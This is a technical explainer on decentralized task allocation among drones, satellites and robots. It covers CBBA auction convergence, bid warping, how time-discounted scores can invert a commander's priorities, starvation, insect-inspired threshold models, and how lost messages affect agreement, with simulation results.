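Mirzaei and Esposito found their example by model checking, in which a computer searches all possible behaviours of a small version of a system for one that breaks a stated property. They described the auctions in Alloy, a language whose software turns the description into a logic problem and looks for a counterexample. They checked whether all agents agree on the winners and winning bids once they have processed a number of messages equal to the number of items times the network diameter.

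They then varied whether scores had diminishing marginal gain and whether an agent that lost an item released or kept the later items in its bundle. Of the combinations they checked, only scores without diminishing marginal gain together with the release of later items failed to settle. The process still settled when only one of these conditions was present.

If agents simply kept their later items to fix this, they would reach agreement in the example using a score that was no longer correct. Agent 1 would hold C with a bid of 30, but C was worth 30 only because agent 1 was also going to do A.

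Mirzaei and Esposito's other tests assumed that an agent may not bid again on an item after another agent has outbid it, though it may bid again on later items that it merely released. When they removed this rule, they found cases in which the agents never agree. A hostile agent could exploit this to block the whole auction, and a faulty one could do so by accident. They suggest that agents sign their messages and record their neighbours' bids so that they can ignore invalid ones, but they leave the design of this defence to later work.

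The models were small. Checking one with three agents and two items took about a day, until a more efficient description of the model cut this to under two hours. A failure found in a team of two is real, and larger teams that follow the same rules can run into it too. Finding no failures in small teams is encouraging, but it doesn't prove that larger teams will avoid them.

### Bids that may only fall

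Rising bids cause the problem, so one solution is to forbid them. In 2009, Choi and colleagues suggested that an agent's bid for a task may never exceed its bid for that task in the previous round. This rule stops the cycle, but it can leave tasks undone. In an example like the one above, both agents have empty bundles and can't bid above zero in the second round. Their bids must then stay at zero in every later round, and Johnson and colleagues point out that nobody ever does either task.

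Their alternative, which they call bid warping, lowers bids along the bundle instead of over time. An agent ranks the tasks by their true scores, but the bid it announces is

c̄ = min(c, c̄ of the task it added last)

where c is the true score and c̄ is the warped bid. The drone in the fuel example would still see that sector 2 is worth 47 after sector 1, and would add it for that reason, but it would announce a bid of 30. To the other drones, its bids look as though they came from a score with diminishing marginal gain. The convergence proof needs nothing more, so the agents settle.

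Warped bids quickly end the otherwise endless cycle. Both agents announce bids of 10 for A and 10 for C. If ties go to the lower agent number, agent 1 wins both items and scores 40, the best total available.

The method works for any score that is repeatable, meaning that the same bundle in the same circumstances always gets the same score. Johnson and colleagues tested it in 2012 on missions where each task earned 50 minus the cost of fuel. They compared it with the usual workaround, in which an agent measures the distance to every task from its starting point so that the scores cannot rise. Agents using the workaround favoured tasks near their starting points. Teams of six using true scores and warped bids scored much higher than those using the workaround, and did about as well as a central greedy planner.

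Warping cannot in general restore the half bound for the true score. The guarantee still holds for the score that the announced bids appear to come from, which no one chose and the principal has no reason to care about. Johnson and colleagues proved useful bounds on the true total for some kinds of score that lack diminishing marginal gain, but for the rest the result can be arbitrarily bad.

Consider two tasks, collecting medicine from a depot and delivering it to a camp. For drone 1, collecting is worth 1, and delivering is worth 100 if it has the medicine and 0 otherwise. Drone 2 is closer to the depot, so collecting is worth 2 to it, but it can't reach the camp. Drone 2 outbids drone 1 for the collection. Drone 1 then has nothing to deliver, and the team scores 2 instead of a possible 101. The result would be the same if the delivery were worth a million, because warping keeps the delivery's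 value out of drone 1's announced bids. A central greedy planner would produce the same result, since it also evaluates one task at a time.

### A constellation that could not wait

*Distributed Observation Scheduling and Sensor Fusion for Large Agile Constellations* (Niziolek, Draves and colleagues, 2026) uses warped bids in a simulation of 108 satellites in low Earth orbit tracking a few dozen moving targets. The satellites form teams, and each team's commander bids for targets on its behalf. The commander runs a small scheduling program that decides where each satellite should point, once with the new target and once without it. The bid is the difference between the two schedules' scores.

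The condition on the scores doesn't hold strictly for the differences that the scheduler produces, even though repeated observations of the same target are worth less and less. The commanders therefore warp their bids.

The commanders also could not use CBBA's usual stopping rule, under which agents wait for a set number of rounds without messages before they treat the assignment as final. This took too much computing time on the satellites, and the commanders would not have finished in time to schedule the observations they were bidding for. Instead, each commander stops after a single round without messages, or when it reaches a maximum number of rounds. It may therefore start work while another commander still claims the same target. Niziolek and colleagues report that this generally leaves few conflicts or none. In their test, conflicts fell to zero after about 57 rounds, but they assumed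 that messages between satellites in view of each other are never lost.

The auction did well on its own measure, keeping the constellation's score within 1% of what a central scheduler achieved, but it did worse at tracking targets, which is the system's purpose. With decentralized processing of the measurements in both cases, the satellites tracked 34.7% of targets to within 5 km when a central scheduler assigned the observations and 19.2% when the auction did.

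Niziolek and colleagues attribute much of the lost observation to the rule that each target has exactly one owner. Neighbouring teams with a good view of a target can't contribute measurements, but the system needs measurements from at least two satellites to start a full track. The score probably didn't reflect this loss because repeated observations add little to it. The scenario was unfavourable, with targets in tight clusters and more satellites than targets. The researchers plan to try shared ownership.

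The result is still a good reason to check what a "guarantee" covers. CBBA's theorems guarantee one holder per task and a good total score. The constellation had almost exactly that, yet it tracked little more than half as many targets. A conflict-free assignment is valuable when a second drone over the same sector is wasted, but a principal may also want two observers. Someone then has to list the second observation as a separate task.

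The table sets each guarantee against the four parts of intent. All four rows assume synchronized rounds and a static, connected network.

| Guarantee | Further assumptions | Tasks | Priorities | Limits | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict-free assignment within N × D rounds, the same as a greedy planner's | Diminishing marginal gain; fixed scores | No task has two holders; a task has none if bundles are full or nobody values it | The highest bid wins first, whatever the principal's ranking | Kept only if the scores rule out forbidden tasks | No guarantee |
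| Total score at least half of the best | As above, plus accurate and consistent information | No single task is safe | Many minor tasks can make up for a major one | A large enough score can outweigh a penalty | Covered only as far as the scores measure it |
| Conflict-free assignment when agents have different information | Diminishing marginal gain; fixed scores | One holder at most, perhaps a badly placed one | The order follows mistaken scores | An agent can break a limit because its map is wrong | No guarantee |
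| Conflict-free assignment with warped bids | Repeatable scores | One holder at most | Announced bids can hide how much a task is worth | Kept only if the scores rule out forbidden tasks | Value that depends on combining tasks can be lost |

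## How can priorities change when nobody decides to change them?

The theorems about CBBA take the scores as given. But a fire commander gives a ranking, such as "the houses before the grassland". Turning that ranking into scores requires figures for how much delay, and how much other work, putting one sector before another is worth, and the ranking doesn't include them.

Engineers often use a time-discounted score, which shrinks with every minute a task has to wait:

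score = value × λ^(arrival time), with λ below 1

*Real-Time Multi-UAV Task Assignment in Dynamic and Uncertain Environments* (Bertuccelli, Choi and colleagues, 2009) describes how a reward that shrinks with time fits searches in which uncertainty grows and service routes on which customers become less satisfied as they wait. Such rewards have diminishing marginal gain.

Let λ be 0.9 and measure time in minutes. A drone is 15 minutes from a major task worth 10 and 2 minutes from a minor task worth 4:

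- major task: 10 × 0.9^15 = 2.06
- minor task: 4 × 0.9^2 = 3.24

The drone bids more for the minor task. To find where the order flips, suppose the drone needs t minutes to reach the minor task and t + Δ to reach the major one. The minor task scores higher when

4 × 0.9^t > 10 × 0.9^(t + Δ)

The t cancels, which leaves 0.9^Δ < 4/10, or

Δ > ln(10/4) / ln(1/0.9) ≈ 8.7 minutes

So the commander's ranking holds only while the major task is less than 8.7 minutes further away than the minor one. In the example it is 13 minutes further. The limit depends on the ratio of the two values and on λ:

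| Major value ÷ minor value | Order flips at (λ = 0.9) | Order flips at (λ = 0.95) |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 8.7 min | 17.9 min |
| 10 | 21.9 min | 44.9 min |
| 100 | 43.7 min | 89.8 min |

With λ at 0.95, the major task in the example would score 4.63 against 3.61 and come first. An engineer who adjusts λ to make routes more efficient can therefore reverse the commander's ranking without changing any of the values that express importance.

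### Two drones that do everything right

Now suppose there is a second drone with its own minor task. Each drone can take one task. Each is 2 minutes from its own minor task, 15 minutes from the major task, and too far from the other drone's minor task to choose it. The team scores 3.24 + 3.24 = 6.48 if both drones do their minor tasks, but 3.24 + 2.06 = 5.30 if one of them does the major task instead.

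CBBA leaves out the major task. The scores are fixed and accurate and have diminishing marginal gain, so the drones agree on the highest-scoring assignment within the guaranteed number of rounds, and no two drones hold the same task. A central planner that compared every possible assignment would also leave out the major task. A better algorithm can't fix this, because the problem is how the scores encode the ranking.

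The drones' choice is a fault only if the commander meant major tasks to come first regardless of delay. If the major task really loses a tenth of its value every minute, two minor tasks done promptly are worth more than one minor task and a major one done late, and the drones have chosen well. Nobody can tell from the numbers alone which the commander meant.

### Larger weights

In the example, raising the major task's value above 15.7 would bring it into the best assignment. But that threshold depends on the distances, and the engineer usually has to set the values before anyone knows where the drones will be.

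A value that works everywhere has to cover the worst case. Suppose some drone with a free slot can always reach the major task within 30 minutes. At worst, the major task is a full 30 minutes away while the drones could do all the minor tasks at once, with no discount. The major task is certain to be in the best assignment if

major value × 0.9^30 > sum of the minor values

and since 1/0.9^30 is about 23.6, its value must exceed 23.6 times that sum. The condition uses the sum because a drone that flies to the major task may have to give up several minor ones. With eleven minor sectors worth 4 each, the major sector needs a value of about 1,040.

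This ensures that the major task is included, but not that it is done first. For example, a minor task worth 4 and a major task worth 100 meet the condition. Suppose a drone with room for both is 15 minutes from the major task and 2 minutes from the minor one, and the two tasks are 14 minutes apart. If the drone does the major task first, it scores 20.59 for that and 0.19 for the minor task 14 minutes later, 20.78 in total. If it does the minor task first, it scores 3.24 and then 18.53, or 21.77 in total. Under CBBA, it would add the major task to its bundle first, then insert the minor task ahead of it in the path. Here the major task waits only one extra minute. But the farther away the major task is, the longer minor tasks can delay it, because each minute of delay loses less value once the discount has already removed most of it.

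Weights also grow quickly as the ranking gains levels. If the commander ranks all twelve sectors and each must outweigh everything below it over the same 30 minutes, the top sector must be worth about 2 × 10^15 times as much as the bottom one. Ordinary 64-bit arithmetic works in steps of 0.25 for numbers of that size, so the bottom sector's score could be lost to rounding when a drone adds up its path.

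### Strict priority

The alternative to adding the objectives together is to minimize them one at a time. *Exact Lexicographic Scheduling and Approximate Rescheduling* (2018) defines this method for objectives F₁, F₂ and so on, in decreasing order of importance. The planner first finds the lowest possible value of F₁. It then minimizes F₂ only among the schedules that keep F₁ at that value, and continues down the list. The method is called lexicographic because it works like alphabetical order, in which the second letter matters only when the first letters are the same.

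*Status Updates with Priorities* (2020) applies the idea to streams of sensor updates that compete for transmission. The scheduler keeps the most important stream's data as fresh as possible, and the less important streams can't affect that stream's service. The scheduler then serves them as well as it can with what remains.

For the two drones, the first objective could be the arrival time at the major task, and the second could be the score from the minor tasks. One drone then flies to the major task while the other does its minor task. Following this ranking lowers the total by 18%, from 6.48 to 5.30.

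Strict priority can lead to absurd trade-offs. Suppose one drone could reach the houses in 15 minutes and another in 14.9, but the second is surrounded by minor sectors that only it can reach. Strict priority sends the second drone to the houses, so the commander loses all those sectors to save six seconds. Few people who say "houses first" mean that. A rule closer to their intent sets a requirement, such as a drone reaching the houses within 20 minutes, and picks the plan with the highest total score among those that meet it.

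Floors have another advantage over weights. Suppose three plans score 10 and 0, 0 and 10, and 4 and 4 on two aims. No weights make the balanced plan win, since its weighted average is always 4 and one of the others always gets at least 5. A commander who requires at least 3 on each aim gets the balanced plan. This limit on weights doesn't always matter. Liang and Cai (2026), in *A Shared Threshold Rule for Ants and Workers*, faced it when they searched for tax and benefit rules that trade off employment, welfare and public cost, but when they checked their weighted solutions with a method based on floors, they found nothing essential that the weights had missed.

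Some robots already use strict priority to govern their own behaviour. In Aznar and colleagues' simulation, each robot runs a behaviour tree, a branching list of conditions and actions that it checks repeatedly from left to right, so items further left take precedence. The robots' bids, however, are based on distance and contain no such order.

### Orders that no agent chose

In the cases so far, the scores were flawed before the mission began. Priorities can also drift during the mission because of how the agents' rules combine.

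One cause is the rule that an agent that loses a task also releases the tasks it added later. Suppose drone 1 holds two nearby sectors and then the houses. Drone 2 finishes early and outbids it for the first sector. Drone 1 releases the other two tasks, finds two new heat spots close by, and fills its bundle with those and the second sector. The houses, which were third on drone 1's list, go to whichever drone has room, probably at the end of its route, even though every drone has followed its rules. The next lost bid can release them again.

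Engineers can limit these cascades. *Decentralizing Coordination in Open Vehicle Fleets for Scalable and Dynamic Task Allocation* (2024) describes CBBA with partial replanning, which allocates a new task quickly without reallocating all the existing ones. However, tasks that aren't reallocated can't make way for a more urgent one. Engineers can also hold new tasks back and release them to the agents in batches. *Embedded Evaluation of Task Admission Coalescing in Decentralized Multi-Robot Systems* (2026) tests this with CBAA, ACBBA, PI and HIPC under five admission policies and three task arrival rates, and compares the computation saved with the extra time targets wait for service. If tasks are batched without regard to importance, an urgent task still has to wait for its batch.

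Priorities can also shift when agents constantly rescore their tasks. Brunet described how changing scores can make an auction keep reassigning tasks, and Bertuccelli and colleagues trace one cause to noisy sensors. Their aircraft use these sensors to identify targets, and a target's identity determines its score. If the aircraft replan after every reading, their assignments change with the noise. A drone halfway between two sectors could turn towards one, then the other, and reach neither for a long time. Bertuccelli and colleagues add that continual reassignment may also lead human operators to make more errors. They propose a version of CBBA that is less sensitive to noise, but they report only preliminary results. A planner that ignores small changes will also be slower to act on the first signs of a real one.

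The same paper contains a less obvious source of drift. Its aircraft bid as if they could fly straight to each target, and plan routes around obstacles only after the assignment is final. This saves a lot of computing, because the aircraft don't have to work out detours for tasks they later lose. It does no harm when obstacles are small compared with the routes, which the researchers assume they are. But if a large restricted zone adds ten minutes to a flight, a drone can win the houses by bidding five minutes and then take fifteen to arrive, when a rival with a clear path could have been there in seven.

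### Tasks postponed indefinitely

If new work keeps arriving, the scoring that left out a major task once in the two-drone example can leave it out forever. Suppose a minor task worth 4 appears 2 minutes from a drone each time it finishes the last one, and the drone stays about 15 minutes from the houses. The minor task scores 3.24 and the houses score 2.06, so the drone takes the minor task. Two minutes later it makes the same comparison and the same choice. Allowing the drone a longer bundle doesn't help, because it would put each new minor task ahead of the houses in its path. With every postponement, the team loses about 0.4 points on the houses and gains about 3 on the minor task.

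The problem gets worse if the discount runs from the moment a task appears, because the houses' score then falls for as long as the drones neglect them. After 20 minutes of waiting, the houses score 10 × 0.9^35, or 0.25, while each new minor task still starts at 3.24.

Researchers who study scheduling call this starvation. A standard cure is to let a task's priority rise as it waits. *Minimizing ℓ₂ Norm of Flow Time by Starvation Mitigation* (2021) examines a rule of this kind for computing jobs:

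priority = time since the job arrived / number of its tasks still to do

A job's priority is the number of minutes it has waited divided by the number of tasks it has left. A job that has waited 30 minutes with ten tasks left has priority 3, so it goes ahead of a job that has waited 2 minutes with one task left, which has priority 2. The paper constructs a sequence of jobs in which this rule needlessly delays many small ones, compared with always running the job with the least work left. Reordering tasks to prevent starvation can therefore also depart from what the principal wanted, because a task's age is no better a measure of its importance than its distance is.

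### Groups in which no agent holds a ranking

Some decentralized groups have no bids at all. The best-known model comes from research on ants, bees and wasps, whose colonies divide their work without anyone in charge. Bonabeau, Theraulaz and Deneubourg (1998) proposed that each task gives off a stimulus, such as the hunger signals of larvae, and that each worker has a threshold for responding to it. The probability that a worker takes up the task is

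P = s² / (s² + θ²)

where s is the strength of the stimulus and θ is the worker's threshold. When the two are equal, the worker starts with probability 0.5. At twice the threshold the probability is 0.8, and at half the threshold it is 0.2. The stimulus changes as

s(next) = s + δ − α × (share of workers on the task)

where δ is the rate at which demand grows and α measures how efficiently the workers reduce it. A neglected task becomes more urgent until even workers with high thresholds respond, the opposite of what happens under a time discount.

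The thresholds can change too. In *Response threshold reinforcement and division of labour in insect societies*, Theraulaz, Bonabeau and Deneubourg model workers whose threshold for a task falls while they perform it and rises while they don't. In a simulation of five initially identical workers and two tasks, three workers came to specialise in the first task and two in the second. In a simulated colony of 100, they removed the 50 specialists in one task and later put them back. If the absence had been long enough, the workers who had replaced them kept the job. The division of labour in such a group therefore depends on its history as well as its present needs.

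Engineers have used the threshold rule to allocate tasks among robots, but its formula has no term for how a principal ranks the tasks by importance. *Response thresholds alone cannot explain empirical patterns of division of labor* (Ulrich, Kawakatsu and colleagues, 2021) simulates a version in which an idle worker checks the stimuli in random order and takes up the first task that triggers a response. If the houses' stimulus is twice a drone's threshold and the grassland's is equal to it, the drone ends up at the houses with probability 0.6, at the grassland with probability 0.3, and idle with probability 0.1.

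This does little harm while the team has enough capacity. A stimulus stops rising when the share of workers on its task equals δ/α, so each task eventually gets the work it needs. The harm is greater when the team is overloaded. Suppose the houses need 70% of the drones' time and the grassland needs 40%, ignoring idle time. The houses never get enough, so their stimulus keeps growing until every free drone that checks it responds. The grassland's stimulus settles at the level where a drone responds 80% of the time. Since drones check the grassland first half the time, it gets the full 40% of the team's time that it needs, while the houses get 60% instead of the 70% they need.

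The grassland gets everything it needs and the houses bear the whole shortfall, even though neither the engineer nor any drone ranked the grassland first. A fixed rule that every drone checks the houses first would restore the ranking. The houses would then get their 70% and the grassland the remaining 30%.

Ulrich and colleagues tracked ants in 120 small colonies whose composition they controlled, and thresholds alone only partly reproduced the results. The simple model predicted that two types of ant would behave more differently when they lived together, but ants of two genetic types became more alike. The researchers could explain all their results only after they let workers in the model differ in efficiency and larvae differ in how much care they demanded. Thresholds alone may therefore not predict how two kinds of robot in one swarm will share the work.

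*A learner-free swarm approximates the explore-exploit equilibrium allocation* (2026) goes further and removes the list of tasks. Its simulated foragers recruit one another once a ratio based on their neighbours reaches a threshold, and the swarm spreads over a landscape of resources with no auctioneer, bids or prices. Because nobody assigns work in such a group, a principal can't compare work assigned with work done, and the only evidence available is where the foragers end up.

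### When a score may only fall

Forbidding agents to raise their bids keeps an auction from running forever, but it also holds down bids on tasks that become urgent while the rule is in force. Suppose the campsite is worth 2 at the start and is 15 minutes from the nearest drone, which bids 0.41. If the wind then turns and the campsite's value rises to 50, its true score becomes 10.3. The drone still can't bid more than 0.41, however valuable the campsite becomes, so a minor task with a bid of 3.24 beats it.

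Warped bids are less rigid, because the cap is the bid for the previous task in the bundle, but the wrong drone can still win. If the nearest drone already holds a minor task with a bid of 3.24, it must also announce 3.24 for the campsite. A second drone with an empty bundle, 20 minutes away, bids 50 × 0.9^20 = 6.08 and wins, so help arrives five minutes later than it could have.

The nearest drone could avoid this by dropping its bundle and bidding again, as ACBBA allows. The rule that prevents endless bidding therefore needs an exception for real emergencies, and someone has to decide what counts as one. If the exception is too easy to trigger, sensor noise will trigger it and the endless bidding will return.

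A new round of bidding helps only if the bids account for the new urgency. Aznar and colleagues' robots ignore urgency when they bid, so a distant high-priority target can trigger a new round, be passed over for nearer tasks, and expire before any robot arrives.

### Welcome adaptation or drift

A good reply to much of this is that a changed order of priorities is often a sign that delegation works. A team that kept to its original order while a campsite burned would be useless.

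The reply is right about many cases, so a changed order is not in itself evidence of drift. Whether it is drift depends on why the order changed, which researchers can test by replaying the mission in simulation with one thing altered.

One replay leaves out the event that seemed to cause the change. If the drones left the houses for the campsite when the wind turned, this replay keeps the wind steady. If they still go to the campsite, some feature of the scores or the bidding caused the move, not the wind.

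Another test keeps the events the same and reverses the principal's ranking of the tasks. In the two-drone example, if the far task is worth 4 and the near ones 10 each, the drones still do the near tasks, just as they did when the far task was the major one. If the order stays the same when the principal's wishes are reversed, those wishes didn't determine it, even if it happened to match them the first time. Robots that bid by distance alone will always fail this test.

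The replays show what caused a change but not whether the principal would want it. *Elements of Scheduling* (2020) describes factories where a job passes through the same furnace several times. Each workstation applies its own priority rule, and in practice a job's priority often rises as it moves along, so a job on its third pass goes ahead of one on its first. No outside event causes this, and the first replay would count it as drift. Yet the rule is sensible, because the factory has already put more value into the job on its third pass. This does no harm to an owner who knows the rule and accepts that reason, but if the owner has just promised a customer a rush order, that order may wait at the furnace behind routine work.

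The final test, the one for purpose, is whether the principal, knowing what the agents knew, would have accepted this order of tasks. The answer can depend on how much of the mission the principal sees. A commander who sees one decision to search a minor sector 2 minutes away before houses 15 minutes away might well approve it. The same commander would not approve thirty such decisions in a row if the houses were still unsearched after an hour. Each step in starvation looks reasonable on its own, so a reviewer has to check how long each important task has waited as well as the latest choice.

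## What happens to the assignment when messages are lost?

CBBA's theorems assume that agents hear from each other in every round. Real radio links often fail because hills block signals, drones fly out of range and transmissions interfere. Agents can make up for much of this by resending messages, but no amount of resending can make them completely sure that they agree.

Halpern and Moses (1990), in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment*, explain the limit with the coordinated-attack problem. Two generals have their armies camped on hills on either side of a valley where the enemy waits. They will win if they attack at the same time, but an army that attacks alone will lose. The generals can communicate only by a messenger, who may get lost or be captured. Neither will attack without being sure that the other will too.

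General A sends General B a message proposing an attack at dawn, and B receives it. A doesn't know that, so B sends back an acknowledgement. Now B doesn't know whether the acknowledgement arrived, and A won't attack without it. A could acknowledge the acknowledgement, but then A wouldn't know whether that message arrived.

Sending more messages doesn't help. Suppose that under some plan, both generals attack once a certain number of messages have been delivered. The sender of the last message can't tell whether it arrived, so that general attacks either way. The generals always attack together under this plan, so the other one must also attack either way. The last message was therefore unnecessary. Repeating the argument removes every message, and B would then have to attack without ever having heard of the attack. The only plans that guarantee neither general attacks alone are those under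 which neither ever attacks.

The generals lack common knowledge, which would mean that both know of the attack, both know that both know, and so on without end. Halpern and Moses proved that the generals need common knowledge to attack, and that when any message may fail, nothing can become common knowledge that wouldn't have become so without any communication. The time of day can become common knowledge if everyone has the same clock, but an agreement can't. No plan is guaranteed to work, even if the second general only has to attack eventually, but a plan can work with high probability.

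Uncertain delays cause a similar problem. If a message takes either no time or ε seconds to arrive, and nobody can tell which, each further level of "A knows that B knows" takes another ε seconds, so common knowledge is never reached. A shared clock solves this when delivery is certain. The sender writes the time on the message, and ε seconds after that time, everyone knows it has arrived.

Delays can also keep missions from finishing, even when every message arrives. In *Embedded Evaluation of Task Admission Coalescing in Decentralized Multi-Robot Systems*, every message arrived 40 milliseconds after it was sent. Of 3,000 simulated missions in which robots had to wait for their own calculations, 60 failed to finish, and 59 of those were ACBBA missions that stalled. All 3,000 finished when the calculations took no simulated time. A robot can't use new messages while it is calculating, so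 it may act on an old table, which could explain the stalls.

### Handing over one task

According to *A computer scientist looks at game theory*, the generals have a problem because they need common knowledge to coordinate and can't get it. Drones that divide up sectors don't have to act at the same moment, but if each task must have exactly one holder, they face a version of the same problem whenever a task changes hands.

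No procedure can pass on tasks over an unreliable link and guarantee that each task has exactly one holder by a deadline. Suppose a procedure could, and drone 1 wants to use it to pass sector 4 to drone 2. If no messages arrive, drone 1 has to keep the sector. Suppose that after several delivered messages, drone 1 gives up the sector and drone 2 searches it. If the last of those messages is lost instead, its sender can't tell the difference and acts as before. The other drone must then act as before too, since exactly one drone must search the sector. The same reasoning applies to each earlier message, so drone 2 would search the sector and drone 1 would leave it even if no messages arrived, which contradicts the requirement that drone 1 keep it in that case.

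Engineers can still choose how a handoff fails. Suppose a quarter of messages get lost. If drone 1 gives up the sector as soon as it sends its message, nobody searches the sector 25% of the time. If drone 1 keeps the sector until drone 2 acknowledges the message, there are three possible results:

- 56% of the time, both messages arrive and drone 2 takes over.
- 25% of the time, the first message gets lost and drone 1 simply keeps the sector.
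- 19% of the time, the acknowledgement gets lost and both drones search the sector.

If drone 1 gives up the sector before drone 2 acknowledges the handover, the sector may be left uncovered, but the two drones will never both cover it. Waiting for the acknowledgement prevents that gap as long as drone 2 doesn't crash afterwards, but it can lead both drones to cover the sector.

### When a teammate goes silent

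Suppose drone 2 was going to search the houses, and drone 1 has stopped receiving its messages. Drone 2 may have crashed, or it may be working normally with a blocked radio. If drone 1 takes over, both drones may search the houses, but if it waits, the houses may not get searched.

Let q be the probability that drone 2 is still working, D the cost of doing the task twice and O the cost of leaving it undone. Drone 1 should take over if

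(1 − q) × O > q × D

or, rearranged, if q is below O/(O + D). If leaving the houses unsearched is ten times as bad as searching them twice, drone 1 should take over unless it is at least 91% sure that drone 2 is still working. Bids don't contain O or D, so the principal has to supply the comparison. Otherwise the engineer who sets the time limit for declaring a drone lost makes the choice, perhaps without realising it.

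How much drone 1 can learn from the silence depends on how messages get lost. If each copy of a message independently has a 25% chance of being lost, three copies all fail with probability 0.25³, or 1.6%. At this loss rate, if the agents in Johnson and colleagues' test had sent each of their 956 messages three times, a listener would still have missed about 15.

Interference often comes in bursts, which makes repeating a message much less useful. Lott and Honary simulate bursts with links that switch between a good state, in which messages arrive, and a bad state, in which they don't. When 25% of messages are lost overall, a bad link has an 85% chance of still being bad for the next message. The chance of losing three copies in a row is then 0.25 × 0.85 × 0.85, or 18%. Spacing the copies ten messages apart would cut this to 2.7%, but the receiver might have to wait much longer.

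Suppose drones report at regular intervals, drone 2 had a 5% chance of crashing, and drone 1 has missed three of drone 2's reports in a row. The probability that drone 2 has crashed is 77% if message losses are independent, but 23% if they come in bursts. Drone 1 should take over drone 2's houses in both cases, because leaving them unsearched is much worse than searching them twice. If the two outcomes were equally bad, drone 1 should take over only if losses are independent.

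ACBBA agents, by contrast, take a long enough silence as a sign that their bundles are settled. Johnson and colleagues found that the right length hardly depended on the number of agents or tasks, so they suggest that agents can learn it, though they note that it may change with communication conditions. A drone that has lost contact hears no objections to its claims, so it can mistake the silence for its teammates' agreement.

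### Links that come and go

Choi and colleagues' guarantee that CBBA reaches agreement still holds when links come and go, provided that the links open during any period of some fixed length, taken together, connect the whole team. For example, drones 1 and 2 might be in contact for one minute and drones 2 and 3 for the next, alternating from then on. The three are never all connected at once, but drone 2 can still pass information from drone 1 to drone 3.

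If every agent keeps passing on what it knows, at least one more agent learns a given piece of news in each such period, so the news reaches all n agents within n − 1 periods. If the periods are long, the drones may have flown to the wrong sectors by then, so a guarantee of eventual agreement may not help.

Random loss doesn't strictly meet the condition, because any fixed period could pass without a single message arriving. Under random loss, agreement is very likely at best. Agents also have to be sending the update when a link opens. CBBA agents exchange their full lists every round, so a later message can replace a lost one. Agents that send only changes to save bandwidth may not resend a lost entry until it changes again.

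### A lasting split

If the team splits into groups that can't reach each other, each group runs its own auction. Both groups may assign the same houses, and neither will find a conflict in its own table. *Decentralized Planning for Complex Missions with Dynamic Communication Constraints* (Ponda, Redding and colleagues, 2010) points out that the work itself can cause such a split, because a vehicle may have to leave radio range to reach its task. The others no longer hear its bid, so in the next round they may give the task to another vehicle. When the two vehicles meet at the task, they may not have time to resolve the conflict before they collide.

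Ponda and colleagues compared three ways of handling splits. In one, every group could bid on every task. In another, a mission control centre assigned each task to the nearest suitable vehicle before every round of planning, and the groups bid only on tasks assigned to their own members. In the last, mission control did this just once for each new task. They flew three small helicopters and three ground vehicles indoors, with a radio range of a tenth of the size of the area:

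| Who may bid | Tasks completed | Fuel used | Mission score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every group, on every task | 22 | 111 | 897 |
| Groups chosen by mission control each round | 37 | 63 | 1,561 |
| Groups chosen once for each new task | 34 | 72 | 1,458 |

Without mission control, the vehicles used more fuel and completed fewer tasks. Ponda and colleagues explain that vehicles were busy travelling to tasks they would never accomplish. Searching one sector twice can therefore leave another unsearched, even if the second search is harmless in itself.

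In simulations with twelve vehicles, the three methods performed about equally once the radio range exceeded roughly 30% of the size of the area, because the team then rarely split. At shorter ranges, the better methods depended on mission control, which needed up-to-date information about the vehicles. A team that has lost contact with its own members may also have lost contact with mission control. And if each task is limited to one group and that group can't do it, the others won't try until mission control steps in.

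Another option is to keep the team connected. *Avoid communication outages in decentralized planning* (Ponda et al., 2010) proposes predicting when the network will split and creating relay tasks, in which a vehicle passes on messages for others. A drone hovering as a relay isn't searching, so the team gives up some work to protect the rest from outages.

### Six algorithms with missing messages

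Lott and Honary's September 2026 benchmark is the broadest of these comparisons of message loss. It covers CBAA, ACBBA, PI, HIPC, DMCHBA and DGA in 112,500 core simulations. Four robots had to visit ten targets on a 19-by-19 grid. The benchmark used 500 layouts under 25 communication conditions. One condition had perfect delivery, and the other 24 combined eight levels of loss, up to a nominal 70%, with three models of how messages fail. Messages failed independently in the first model, in bursts in the second, and more often between robots that were far apart in the third.

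A separate static test measured whether robots could agree on a plan before moving. Lott and Honary called an allocation viable if every target appeared exactly once in the robots' routes. They called it stable if it appeared at three checks in a row and then stayed the same for ten more rounds. Each trial ended after 500 rounds at the latest. CBAA did not take part because its robots hold only one target each. The table gives results out of 100 trials:

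| Method | Viable, no loss | Stable, no loss | Viable, 50% loss | Stable, 50% loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACBBA | 100 | 98 | 35 | 9 |
| PI | 97 | 70 | 18 | 3 |
| DGA | 100 | 100 | 5 | 4 |
| HIPC | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| DMCHBA | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Message loss didn't affect DMCHBA in this test, because its robots send no allocation messages and all had the same information about starting positions and targets. Its perfect result therefore shows what robots can do with identical information, not that they can recover information they missed. HIPC robots exchange claims, but they also plan for their teammates. Because all the robots were stationary in known positions, these predicted plans probably agreed from the start.

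ACBBA and PI often reached a viable allocation and then lost it. PI had trouble even with perfect delivery, so message loss can't account for all of its failures at 50% loss. DGA usually failed earlier, because its robots share complete plans in fragments and can't use a plan until every fragment has arrived. If a plan took five fragments, it would arrive whole only 3% of the time at 50% loss. DGA's median computing time also fell by about half, but this was because the robots usually had no plan to work with.

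In the full missions the robots moved, so even DMCHBA needed messages about the others' positions. The teams still finished almost as quickly when each message had an independent 40% chance of being lost. The longest route any robot took rose from 22.1 to 24.9 steps with DMCHBA, and from 21.9 to 24.4 with DGA.

Lost messages could increase total travel much more than finishing time, so a commander who looked only at finishing time could miss most of the increase. When PI was set to minimize total travel, the team travelled 62.5 steps with perfect delivery and an average of 105.9 across the lossy conditions. With only ten targets to visit, the PI robots made an average of 3.4 duplicate visits per mission, compared with 1.3 for HIPC robots and 1.2 for DGA robots.

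The robots duplicated work because each one crosses a target off its list only after visiting it or receiving a report that another robot was there. If the report is lost, the robot keeps the target on its list and may go to a place another robot has already visited. Missions also continue until the team has visited every target, so lost messages lead to delay and duplication, and the benchmark can't show how often a team that stopped earlier would have left targets unvisited.

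The benchmark can't test limits on the robots' movement either. Before a robot moves, it announces which cell it will enter so that the others can keep clear, and Lott and Honary exempted these announcements from loss. That makes it easier to compare the allocation methods, but a real radio fault would block both announcements and bids.

### Long lists of promises

*Bundle Length Tradeoffs in Decentralized Multi-Robot Task Allocation Under Degraded Communications* (Lott and Honary, 2026) examines how many future tasks each robot should hold. Lott and Honary ran 300 ten-target missions for each of three algorithms and six maximum bundle lengths, with perfect message delivery and with 25% independent message loss.

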